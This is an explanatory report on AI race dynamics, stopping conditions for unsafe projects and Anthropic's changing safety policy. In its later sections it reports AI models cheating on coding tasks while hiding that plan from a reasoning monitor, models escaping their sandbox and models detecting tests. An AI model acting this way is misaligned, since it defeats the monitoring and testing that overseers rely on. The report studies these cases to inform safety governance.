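In Gan's scenario, restraint by one developer reduces the risk by 27% as much as the same restraint applied as a rule to all three. The share is about the same for a milder restraint, in which developers cut capability research to 10%. The risk falls to 68% if one developer makes this cut and to 52% if all three do.

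Most of that benefit comes from nearly removing one of three sources of danger, rather than from rivals following the example. If the two rivals had stayed at 50%, the risk would still have fallen from 75% to about 61%. Their slowdown, from 50% to 35%, lowers it by only another four percentage points.

In Gan's model, when one developer slows down slightly, its rivals' response depends on the size of the prize and the number of developers. With two developers, the other always slows down too. With three, the others slow down only if the prize is more than three times the value of the business each would keep anyway, and with four, it must be more than eight times that value. If the prize is smaller, they speed up.

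Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn are more hopeful about restraint in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026). In their model, firms race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people, and must divide limited resources between speed and safety. UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the three work, reports that if one firm can convincingly commit to going slower, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. But in Gan's scenario a mere promise to go slower would not last, because any developer that slowed down could gain by speeding up again.

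### More competitors, fewer chips

In most of these models, a race with more competitors is more dangerous. The risk in Gan's scenario is 53% with two developers instead of three, and 81% with four or five. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts more of it from safety to speed. In their model, beyond a certain number, firms keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. A catastrophe would harm a firm just as much if it had dropped out, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

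Polborn (2025) had reached a different conclusion a year earlier in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*. In that model, players push a dangerous activity towards an unknown threshold beyond which nobody survives. The danger arises once there are two competitors, and further players make everyone somewhat less reckless. The disagreement matters for competition policy because, if Polborn's model is the better description, merging five developers into three would not improve safety, and only reducing them to a single project would remove the danger.

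Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues show how a government's attempt to slow all firms by limiting chips can backfire. Giving each firm fewer resources always delays AGI but doesn't always make it safer. In a crowded race, where firms expect AGI to leave them worse off, cutting their resources lowers the risk. When there are few firms and each expects to benefit from AGI, a cut leaves them with less to spend on safety and can raise the risk. According to UChicago Harris, Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then giving them enough support to pursue both safety and new capabilities.

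Gan's remedy is more unusual. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each developer's research would increase a danger they all share. Developers would then slow to the pace a common rule would set, even without one. Real open releases fall well short of this. They come late, companies withhold some research, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

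### When two rivals can keep a slow pace

In Gan's model, developers choose one speed for the whole period. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that watch each other and adjust, as real companies do. Each can change speed at any moment, from a standstill to full speed, while safety research and institutions advance at their own steady rate. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays within what safety research can handle. Once it goes beyond that, both firms face a risk of disaster that grows with the distance, and a disaster ends the profits of both.

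The two firms can race, or they can pace themselves, moving forward together only as fast as safety does. If one pulls ahead, the other races to catch up, so a lead doesn't last. What happens depends on the hazard:

- When it is low, the firms race.
- In a middle range, either outcome can last. Each firm races if it expects the other to race and holds back if it expects the other to hold back.
- When it is high, racing stops being stable and pacing remains.

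How high the hazard must be for pacing to benefit the firms depends on how much growth they give up. Suppose, for illustration, that profits grow by 20% a year when both firms go at full speed, and that safety advances half as fast. Pacing then lowers their growth to 10% a year, so it benefits them jointly only if racing carries a hazard above 10% a year. Both firms must also believe the hazard is that high, because a chief executive who estimates it at 2% will race even if the true figure is higher.

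Faster safety research and patience about profits both make pacing easier to sustain. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that fear alone will produce restraint. It cites work showing that people who see a greater risk of catastrophe become more impatient and invest less in preventing one. Greater danger could therefore both encourage restraint and weaken it.

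Secrecy makes pacing harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model. If a firm can hide new capabilities until it deploys them, it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, and the longer it can hide them, the more tempting this becomes. Developers do use their models internally before release. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, information is dangerous because teams choose once and can't respond to what the others do, so knowing that a rival is close only makes them cut precautions. When firms can respond, openness lets each check that the other is holding back. Over a year or two, developers are more like the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, though in the last weeks before a launch they may be more like Armstrong and colleagues' teams.

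Restraint by one side also achieves less in the two-firm model than in Gan's, because the hazard depends only on the most advanced firm. If two firms are level and one stops while the other carries on as before, the hazard doesn't fall at all, whereas in Gan's model each developer accounts for a third of it. Which assumption is closer to the truth depends on the kind of accident. A developer that stops training can't let a model escape from its own test environment, but it also can't prevent a catastrophe that only the most capable model could cause.

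### People playing the race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them to race for money, with each player acting as a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half. Each player earned 1 unit if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player earned 0.6.

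The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. At the end, the player with the most steps won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. But winners, unlike losers, could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe.

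Before collecting data, the researchers preregistered two main predictions. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected people's general taste for risk, measured by a choice among gambles, to predict their play. The results supported neither prediction. In the main analysis, which covers 338 participants and 2,888 decisions from the second round on, players in both groups chose Unsafe 56% of the time, and their choice of gamble did not predict their play.

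The researchers added the 10% group after seeing how the other groups had played. These players chose Unsafe 64% of the time, a statistically significant difference. But the groups also differed in other ways. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group, and once the researchers controlled for nationality and other factors, the effect of the maximum risk was no longer significant.

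The rules of the game may explain why even a maximum risk of 90% deterred so few players. Only someone who plays Unsafe every time faces that risk. Two players who choose Safe for nine rounds tie and get 59 units each. A player who plays Unsafe once against a rival who always plays Safe wins outright with about 110 units and has only a 10% risk of losing them, for an average of about 99.

After the preregistered tests failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. Such exploratory findings are more likely to be flukes, because researchers can try many patterns and report those that appear. The clearest pattern was that players appeared to copy their rivals. In one of the simpler analyses, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had just done so. But the link to the rival's last move was only borderline significant (p = 0.057) in an analysis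 that allowed for some pairs playing Unsafe more than others throughout, so some of the apparent copying may reflect lasting differences between pairs. Players who opened with Unsafe also tended to play it more later.

The evidence on falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one further behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe. This result was significant when the analysis accounted for players' opening moves (p = 0.048) but not when it left them out (p = 0.113). But among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest that those who were ahead were more likely to choose it again. Players who were behind may also have switched to Unsafe partly because of the rules, rather than from fear of falling behind. Only winners can suffer a setback, so a losing player can choose Unsafe for the extra money at almost no risk.

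### Language models in the same game

In August 2026 Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the game to language models. Both researchers from the human experiment took part. Over the first five rounds, the seven models differed far more from each other than the human groups had:

| Player | Share of Unsafe moves |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
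| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano comes close to the human average, but players with the same average can play differently. People used all eleven common patterns of moves that the researchers found, while most models used only a few.

Pham and colleagues also tested whether a model could follow the game, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model outside the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time and the expected payoff only 17%. Giving it the arithmetic for each move raised its share of Unsafe choices from 52% to 61%. In another test, the researchers replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q and varied the story around the same rules, and the model's choices shifted by up to 34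 percentage points. A model that plays Safe may therefore be responding more to the word than to the payoffs.

The researchers also ran races with three to five models, while the human experiment never had more than two players. More players did not consistently lead to more Unsafe moves. GPT-5-nano behaved somewhat like the worried players who fell behind in the human study, choosing Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading or tied for the lead. When the prompt gave its company a risk-loving executive, the pattern reversed, and it chose Unsafe 50% of the time in last place and 63% in the lead. A few words of instruction mattered more than position in the race, so these results are weak evidence of how competition affects anyone else.

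### From the game to a company

The human experiment is most relevant to whether competitors react to each other. If people do respond to a rival's Unsafe move with their own, a model in which firms adjust to their rivals, like Fudenberg and Koh's, is a better starting point than one in which they choose once. Restraint could then spread the same way, though the experiment didn't test a player who had publicly promised to stay Safe.

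Danger affected people's choices in the experiment much less than theory predicted. In Fernández Domingos and Han's own race model, players gradually adopt whichever strategy has the highest payoff. Pham and colleagues calculate that, at its main settings, the model predicts Unsafe play 99% of the time at a maximum risk of 10%, 98% at 60% and only 2% at 90%. People chose Unsafe 64%, 56% and 56% of the time at those risk levels. The model came close to these results only when the researchers added a lot of randomness. Several of these models predict a sharp switch from racing to restraint once the danger passes some level, but real decision-makers may not behave that way.

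The other predictions remain untested on people. Every race between people had two players who could see each other's moves, progress and accumulated risk, so the experiment didn't test the effects of secrecy or the number of competitors. Nobody played under a common rule, so Gan's estimate that one developer's restraint achieves 27% of what a common rule would achieve rests entirely on the equations and their assumptions. The experiment also doesn't show that competition makes people act less safely, because every participant had a competitor. Testing that would have required a group playing alone for the same money.

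A company also differs from a player with £2 at stake. Its board, safety staff, lawyers and investors can debate a decision for weeks, while a participant had two minutes. It can sign a contract with a rival or ask a government for a rule. In the game, the risk fell only on the player who took it, but much of the harm from an unsafe AI model falls on outsiders. People probably take more risks when others bear the harm, so the game may understate the problem in this respect.

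Companies' behavior fits the copying pattern only some of the time. Altman's promise of earlier releases after DeepSeek released R1 fits it. OpenAI's pause in August 2026, which Anthropic did not match, is harder to explain with a simple race model. The pause came soon after the Hugging Face breach, and no player in the experiment faced a similar event before choosing the next move.

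## Why unsafe projects should be allowed to fail

Competition gives developers reasons to hurry, but a developer can also cause harm by refusing to give up a project after its own tests have gone badly. Suppose a company has spent $1 billion training a model, and its safety team then finds that the model is dangerous. The argument for letting such a project fail has three steps:

1. The $1 billion is a sunk cost, meaning that the company can't get it back whatever it decides. Only the costs and benefits still to come should count.
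2. The people who started the project tend to judge it too kindly, so they may continue where a newcomer would stop.
3. If no test result could make the company cancel, its tests have no consequence when they turn up a danger that nobody can repair.

Economists broadly agree about sunk costs, but the evidence on the claim about kind judges is more mixed than it appears in management textbooks.

### Release, delay or cancel

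Suppose an AI model would earn its developer $300 million but has a flaw with a 5% chance of causing $10 billion of harm. The expected harm from releasing it now is $500 million. Repairing the flaw first would cut the chance to 0.5% and the expected harm to $50 million, but the delay would cost the developer $100 million. If the developer would bear a share *L* of the harm itself, for instance through lawsuits or lost customers, its expected gain in millions of dollars is 300 − 500*L* from releasing now, 200 − 50*L* from delaying, and zero from cancelling.

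| Share of the harm the developer bears | Release now | Delay and repair | Cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $250m | $195m | 0 |
| 40% | $100m | $180m | 0 |
| 70% | −$50m | $165m | 0 |
| 100% (the result for everyone together) | −$200m | $150m | 0 |

The training bill appears nowhere in the table, because it would lower every figure by the same amount.

The developer prefers the delay if 450*L* is greater than 100, meaning that it bears more than 22% of the harm. If nobody can repair the flaw, the developer has to choose between releasing and cancelling, and it cancels only if it bears more than 60%. A developer that bears 40% will therefore wait for a repair if one is possible, but will release the model if not.

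Competition makes waiting less attractive. If a rival wins customers during the delay, raising the developer's cost to $250 million, the developer prefers to delay only when it bears more than 56% of the harm. The total cost to society may be no higher than before, since the rival earns much of what the developer loses.

Whether a delay is worthwhile also depends on how much it reduces the risk. If the extra work cut the chance of harm only from 5% to 4%, it would prevent $100 million of expected harm at a cost of $100 million, and even a developer that bore all the harm would gain nothing by waiting. In Gan's race model, too, slowing down helps only because safety research continues in the meantime.

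The same figures can be used to estimate the value of testing. Suppose one model in ten has the flaw that nobody can repair, and a test always finds it. If the developer cancels that model, society as a whole avoids a loss of $200 million, an average of $20 million for each model tested. The test saves nothing if the developer releases the model anyway.

A real chance of being stopped may also change what engineers do before the test. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei is open to limits on computing power for AI research but prefers rules that block training or deployment until safeguards are ready, because such rules create incentives to build safer technology.

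### Do people cling to failing projects?

Escalation of commitment is psychologists' term for putting more into a failing project because one has already put so much into it. The best-known experiment on it is in *Knee-deep in the big muddy* (Staw, 1976). Undergraduates acted as an executive of a struggling company with $10 million of extra research money. After seeing past sales and earnings, they chose whether to give the money to the company's consumer products or its industrial products.

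The story then skipped ahead five years. Half of the students learned that the division they had picked was still losing money while the other had recovered, and half learned the reverse. Each student now had $20 million to divide between the two divisions. Other students never made the first choice and learned that a different executive had made it.

Students who had chosen a division themselves and got bad news gave it 64.8% of the new money, or about $13 million. Those who got good news gave theirs 46.0%, or about $9.2 million. Bad news had less effect on students who had inherited the decision. *Escalation Bias*, a later paper by the marketing researchers Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993), reports these percentages and points out a weakness in the design. The students did not have enough information to work out which division would earn more from the money. They could defend either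 choice, so the difference in behavior that Staw found does not show that anyone made a mistake.

Several attempts to repeat the result have failed. Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek used Staw's case materials but changed the subject from research to advertising or product design. Over seven comparisons with 365 students, the original choice received an average share of 54.1% after bad news and 55.2% after good news. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, 2021) translated the original scenario into Polish. Its participants, also 365 people, gave more to whichever division was doing well, regardless of who had made the first choice. But they did not have to justify the first choice in writing, as Staw's students did. An executive who has defended a project to a board may be more like Staw's students in that respect.

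Other recent results are more favorable to Staw. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered replication, found partial support for his work. Martens and Orzen's *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action* (2021) used experimental economics and found that people reacted differently to bad news when it meant a financial loss and they had made the first investment themselves.

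Better evidence supports the simpler idea that money already spent makes people more willing to continue. *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* (Roth, Robbert and Straus, 2014) combined 100 results from research published between 1976 and 2013. The average effect was 0.44 standard deviations in decisions about whether to continue a project. If responses follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people with money already in a project are keener to continue than the average person without. The effect was larger when more time had passed since the first investment, and a background in economics did not reliably reduce it. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect* (Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell, 2020), people worked to earn a lottery and could then swap it for a plainly better one. Twenty-three percent kept the worse one, though ordinary attachment to things one owns explained about a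 third of the effect.

Few of these participants resembled the head of an AI project. Roth and colleagues found only three samples of non-students who knew economic decision-making well. But Dunegan, Barton and Duchon, in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, ran their test inside a working organization and found conditional support for giving the later decision to someone who had not made the first one. Sleesman, a management researcher who reviewed this literature with three colleagues, says positivity contributes to escalation in many settings. He cites an English hospital that continued unsafe practices for more than a decade.

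Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek note that if a manager's future depends on having no bad decisions on record, supporting a failing project until it succeeds can be sensible for the manager but wasteful for the company. Someone who would lose a bonus by admitting failure has this incentive even if Staw's effect turns out to be small. A developer therefore has a reason to bring in someone new to judge the project, however the dispute over replications ends.

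### What drug companies gained by stopping sooner

Drug companies end most of their projects before a drug reaches the market, so they have more practice at stopping projects than almost any other industry. In 2011 AstraZeneca revised its research strategy after several years of below-average productivity. *Lessons learned from the fate of AstraZeneca's drug pipeline* (2014) describes the company's review of its small-molecule projects from 2005 to 2010 and the "5R" framework that resulted. Teams had to show that they had the right target in the body, the right tissue, the right safety, the right patients and the right commercial potential. The company also tried to encourage "truth seeking", so that staff would look for reasons to doubt a drug as well as reasons to continue.

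In 2005–2010, 4% of the compounds that AstraZeneca nominated as candidate drugs got through phase III, the last and largest round of trials before approval. In 2012–2016 the figure was 19%.

In 2002, Eli Lilly founded Chorus, a small unit that runs separately from the rest of the company's research. Chorus takes a compound as far as the first evidence that it works in patients, using outside contractors for much of the labor, and then passes successful compounds to other teams. Its job is to find out quickly and cheaply whether a compound works, so its staff have done their job even if the answer is no. Lilly has reported large savings in time and money compared with conventional development.

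AstraZeneca's improvement is large, but a comparison of before and after can't establish that the 5R framework caused it:

- The company started from a bad period, so some recovery was likely anyway. Genetics and laboratory methods also improved over those years.
- AstraZeneca employees who owned its shares published the analysis.
- According to BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018), the data cover well-established targets and conventional kinds of drug. Unfamiliar biology would be a harder test.
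- A success rate can rise without producing more drugs. A company that nominates 100 compounds and succeeds with 4% gets four drugs, and so does one that nominates 21 and succeeds with 19%. The second company has saved a lot of money, but the rate doesn't tell us how many good compounds it rejected.

Comparing Chorus with other teams over the same years controls for changes over time, but the result still depends on whether Chorus received compounds as difficult as the other teams' compounds.

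### When doubters have to prove the danger

On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared that rubber seals in the boosters would stiffen in the cold and recommended waiting for at least 53°F, the temperature of the coldest earlier launch. After NASA managers objected, Thiokol's managers talked among themselves. One told the head of engineering to put on his management hat, and the company withdrew its advice. A seal failed and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board.

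Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the presidential commission on the accident that Thiokol normally had to show that it was safe to fly, but that night had to show that it was unsafe. This mattered because the evidence was unclear, which puts whoever has to prove their case at a disadvantage. The engineers had seen the worst damage on the coldest flight, but they had also seen damage on a flight at 75°F.

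The commission later looked at every flight, including those without seal damage. Seals had been damaged in all four launches at 63°F or below, but in only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. Thiokol and NASA already had these figures, but the engineers had a few hours to make their case and did not compare them this way. If the managers who wanted to launch had been required to show that the seals would work in the cold, the lack of this analysis would have kept the shuttle on the ground.

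In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that the managers followed NASA's normal procedures, had come to accept a little more damage with each flight, and found the engineers' case weak by the agency's own technical standards. This contradicts the popular view that they knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. If she is right, more conscientious managers might not have saved the crew, which makes the rule about who has to prove what more important. We can't learn from one disaster how often doubters are right, because nobody investigates the launches that went well after someone objected.

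Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule for its most serious monitoring alerts, anyone who wants to continue has to show that the alert is false.

### Where AI differs

AstraZeneca had a selfish reason to stop weak projects, because it paid for the expensive trials in which ineffective drugs fail. A dangerous AI model, however, may work very well and sell for years before it harms anyone, if it ever does. Better judgment inside the company therefore doesn't solve the problem in the worked example, where a well-informed developer with a small *L* chooses to release the model.

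Drug companies also need a regulator's approval before they can sell a drug. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares frontier models to cars, airplanes and drugs, and proposes that a government should be able to block or reverse the release of a model that fails high safety standards. Outside testers would examine four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under such a rule, a developer could not release an unsafe model without fixing it, even if others would bear most of the harm.

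Danger is harder to measure in AI than in medicine or spaceflight. A clinical trial with thousands of patients gives a rate of side effects, and the shuttle had flown 24 times before Challenger's last launch. Every frontier model is new, some can detect when they are being tested, and there is no count of catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. In practice, the 5% in the worked example would be someone's estimate, and colleagues who want to release the model could dispute it.

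Cancelling an AI model is in one respect easier than cancelling a drug. Amodei says a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through regulation, so a company that drops one may wait a long time for a replacement. A frontier AI developer often has a successor within months, so it mainly loses the income from those months and perhaps its lead.

### Repair it or let it fail?

A safety team that finds a flaw can help to repair it or can let the project miss its release. In the worked example, repair leaves everyone together $150 million better off, while cancelling gains them nothing, provided the team continues until the chance of harm is down to 0.5%. If the pass mark is 2% and the builders stop there, the expected harm is $200 million, which cancels out what the release earns after the cost of the delay. A developer that bears a tenth of the harm still expects to gain $180 million,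 so it has little reason to pay for further repairs.

Repairs can also teach a model to pass a test without making it safer. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, describes such a case. They had one model read the written reasoning of another that was learning to code, and penalized the second when its reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. The second model kept cheating but learned to leave the plan out of its reasoning.

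Luck can have a similar effect. Suppose a test misses a dangerous model 10% of the time, and the builders retest the model after repairs that don't make it any safer. If the attempts are independent, the model has a 41% chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

Some critics object to an entire type of repair, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favors the kind they prefer. The technique began partly as safety research, but they say it made chatbots pleasant enough to sell, which drew money into the AI race and left deeper problems unsolved. Paul Christiano, who helped develop it, replied in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that withholding the technique would have led people to underestimate AI for longer, with faster and more abrupt progress once they noticed.

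Christiano's reply is persuasive for repairs that somebody else would soon have found. A safety team that withholds an easy fix gains little and may lose its influence over the project. The reply is less persuasive when the flaw calls for expensive retraining and the builders want a filter that hides the symptom. A team can tell the two situations apart by asking whether anyone can explain what caused the flaw, and whether the repaired model also passes a test that its builders have never seen. If the flaw keeps returning in new forms, letting the project fail is the better choice. It also shows the next project's engineers that they can't count on the safety team to rescue them.

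Johnson quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic held back new models while it improved its misuse classifiers, which detect dangerous requests. Better classifiers can be enough to prevent customers from misusing a model, but they do little about a model that misbehaves on its own inside the company.

### If a less careful rival takes the lead

The most common objection is that a cautious developer only makes room for a reckless one. In the worked example, the delay lowers the chance of harm by 4.5 percentage points, so it reduces the total risk unless it raises the rival's chance of causing similar harm by more than that. This could happen if the rival gained a dangerous lead, or if it had a much less safe model and took over most of the customers. It is unlikely if the rival would have released the same model on the same day anyway. However, restraint by one developer achieves only about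 27% as much as a common rule, by Gan's calculation.

Anthropic's answer to the objection is the "race to the top", a phrase people use for two different strategies. Bau (2026), in *Dario's Weird Race to the Top*, describes Amodei's argument as building the most powerful AI first, so that a company concerned with safety sets the norms. On that view, cancelling a leading model would greatly weaken the company's influence, which depends on its lead. Amodei rejected this reading in November 2026, and Johnson quotes him as writing that the phrase "does not mean rushing to build safe AI faster than others". He meant showing by example that responsible practices are possible and using market-like forces to spread them. Cancelling a model can set such an example, and it may be the most convincing one a company can give. But Johnson also reports Amodei suggesting that Anthropic won't stand by alone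 while competitors overtake it.

Critics doubt that the example works. *Anthropic has solved alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that Anthropic designed its original safety framework to get competitors to adopt similar commitments, and asserts that they didn't. That is partly unfair, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind both published safety frameworks within a year of Anthropic's first, which came out in September 2023. The criticism is stronger if it refers to firm promises to stop, which are much harder to find.

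The post also mocks the reasoning that a company that pauses helps nobody because developers with no safety culture will overtake it. This reasoning can excuse any release, since there is always a rival. A developer that relies on it should be able to name a test result that would make it give up its lead. If it can't, its tests have the problem described in the third step of the argument.

### What a delay withholds

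Delaying a model also delays its benefits to customers, which the worked example leaves out. Delay makes everyone together $350 million better off than immediate release, so it is still the better choice unless customers lose more than that by waiting. Customers who can use last month's model or a competitor's probably lose much less than the full value of the new one.

The losses are larger if every developer stops. Jones (2024), an economist, asks in *The A.I. Dilemma* how much risk of extinction would be worth taking for much faster growth. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses value. In his model, if each doubling of income is worth as much as the last, enormous growth justifies a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the value of extra income falls faster, higher consumption justifies very little risk. Even then, more risk is justified if AI would also help people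 live much longer, since the risk to life is weighed against lives saved.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) focuses on how superintelligence could lengthen people's lives. He compares developing it to risky surgery for a disease that is otherwise fatal, because everyone now alive will die of something if medicine doesn't improve. He finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting if only the interests of existing people count. Someone who also cares about future generations would accept much less risk, because extinction would prevent all future lives and a delay of some years would not.

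Neither argument is a reason to release a model that has failed its tests, because both concern AI as a whole, and dropping one model among many hardly changes when the technology arrives. Under many of the assumptions he tries, Bostrom recommends moving quickly towards powerful AI and then pausing briefly before full deployment, when safety researchers would have the actual system to study. But he warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

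Amodei would let governments block unsafe models, but he worries that regulators will be too slow to approve the medicines and other inventions that AI helps produce.

### Sound projects cancelled by mistake

A company that cancels projects readily will sometimes cancel a sound model. Suppose that 20 of every 100 projects have a flaw that nobody can repair, and that a test flags 18 of these along with eight sound ones. Cancelling all 26 saves society $3.6 billion on the flawed models and gives up $2.4 billion on the sound ones, for a net gain of $1.2 billion. If a second test at $20 million a project could clear the eight sound models, testing all 26 would cost $520 million and still recover most of the $2.4 billion. A company should therefore usually respond to an alarming result by pausing the project and checking again, then cancel if the danger is confirmed.

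Companies find it hard to learn how often they drop a promising project too soon. In *How decision failures shape escalation of commitment* (2026), Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester call this an omission error, and they call persisting with a project that fails a commission error. Commission errors are visible, and their rate ranges from 40% to over 80% in some industries. A firm often discovers an omission error only when a competitor succeeds with something similar.

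Nickel and colleagues also ran two experiments with a total of 302 innovation managers to see how such errors affect the next decision. After an omission error, managers expected to feel more regret if they dropped another project. This expected regret made managers who were strongly oriented towards gains more likely to persist with a new project that was failing. A developer that cancels a sound model and then watches a rival profit from a similar one may therefore find it harder to stop the next dangerous project.

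## Writing the stopping conditions in advance

A company that waits for a bad test result before deciding what counts as too dangerous can usually find a reason to continue, such as that the test was unfair or that a small repair will do. A stopping condition is meant to prevent this. It is a test result or event, written down in advance, that requires a delay, pause or cancellation. The people who write it don't know which project it will stop, so they can decide how much danger is acceptable without thinking about what they would lose by stopping. Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their predictions about the race game for a similar reason.

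Conditions set in advance are also useful before any test fails. Engineers know what standard the model has to meet, sales staff know that the launch date is provisional, and outsiders can check afterwards whether the company kept its word. But the people who write the conditions know less than those who apply them later, since models change quickly and tests go out of date. Frontier developers publish their conditions in safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous capabilities they test for and how they respond to finding one.

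### A sound condition and a defective one

A usable condition has five parts: a measured capability or behavior, a threshold, a required action, a named person who decides whether the model has reached the threshold, and the evidence needed to resume. Suppose a developer worries that a model will escape its sandbox and get into other people's systems, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026. Here are two invented conditions for that risk.

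| Part | Sound condition | Defective condition |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Whether the model reaches any system outside its sandbox during 300 hacking tasks that its builders have never seen, according to network logs | Whether the model shows "concerning autonomy" |
| Threshold | One escape | A "significant" increase in risk |
| Required action | Halt all training and internal use that involves network access within 24 hours | Take "appropriate" measures before wider release |
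| Who decides | The head of security, who does not report to the project's managers | The company |
| Evidence to resume | A written explanation of the cause, and no escapes in 300 new tasks run by outside testers | The team's confidence that it has fixed the problem |

Both conditions could look acceptable in a published policy. But if the model escapes twice, managers under the defective condition can call that insignificant, add a filter and carry on without breaking any rule. Under the sound condition, anyone with the logs can tell whether the company had to stop and whether it did.

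Specific numbers also let testers calculate how likely a test is to miss a problem. If the model escapes in 1% of tasks, and the tasks are independent, the chance of seeing at least one escape in 300 tasks is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. If it escapes in 0.1% of tasks, the chance is only 26%, and the testers would need about 3,000 tasks to reach 95%. At that lower rate, a model doing a million such tasks a day inside the company would still escape about 1,000 times a day. Three hundred clean runs are therefore weak evidence that the model is safe to use on that scale, and weaker still if the model can tell when it is being tested.

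A developer can't choose every test years ahead, but it can set the threshold and the action it will take when a model crosses it, and let staff replace an old test with a harder one. It can also apply any loosening of the rule only to models whose training hasn't started, so that nobody can loosen the rule for a model whose results they have already seen.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are levels of capability and the safeguards each would need. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The policy described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels largely undefined, and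 Anthropic hoped to define them once it knew more.

Version 2.0, in October 2024, kept the promise but made the testing more flexible. Staff now had to make a case that a model was far enough from each threshold, rather than run tests chosen in advance. Anthropic lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six because it had found that the shorter interval led teams to favor frequent tests over good ones. It also admitted that, under the first version, it had finished one round of tests three days late and had run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability.

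Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk below acceptable levels.

### What version 3.0 dropped

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced its entire *Responsible Scaling Policy* with version 3.0. The company no longer promises to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its rivals do, or to pause if it can't. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

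Several things took the place of the old promise:

- Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it has to explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks.
- An outside reviewer must examine a report if it covers "highly capable" models and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version.
- A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals, which Anthropic calls "not hard commitments". One goal in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* was to build, by January 1, 2027, an in-house method of finding jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) at least as good as all the participants in its public bounty program. Anthropic finished in October 2026. The goal had a measure and a date, but no model would have had to wait if the company had missed it.
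- Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons. This is the nearest thing left to an unconditional rule, and it concerns safeguards the company already had.
- An appendix lists situations in which Anthropic will delay because of what its competitors are doing.

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since. As of December 2, 2026, it listed version 3.4, in effect since July 8, as current.

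### When Anthropic still has to delay

The appendix on competitors is the part of the new policy that most resembles a stopping condition. It applies to highly capable models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires a delay in two situations:

1. Anthropic has such a model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
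2. Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It must then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

If a competitor merely introduces a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but does not necessarily promise a delay.

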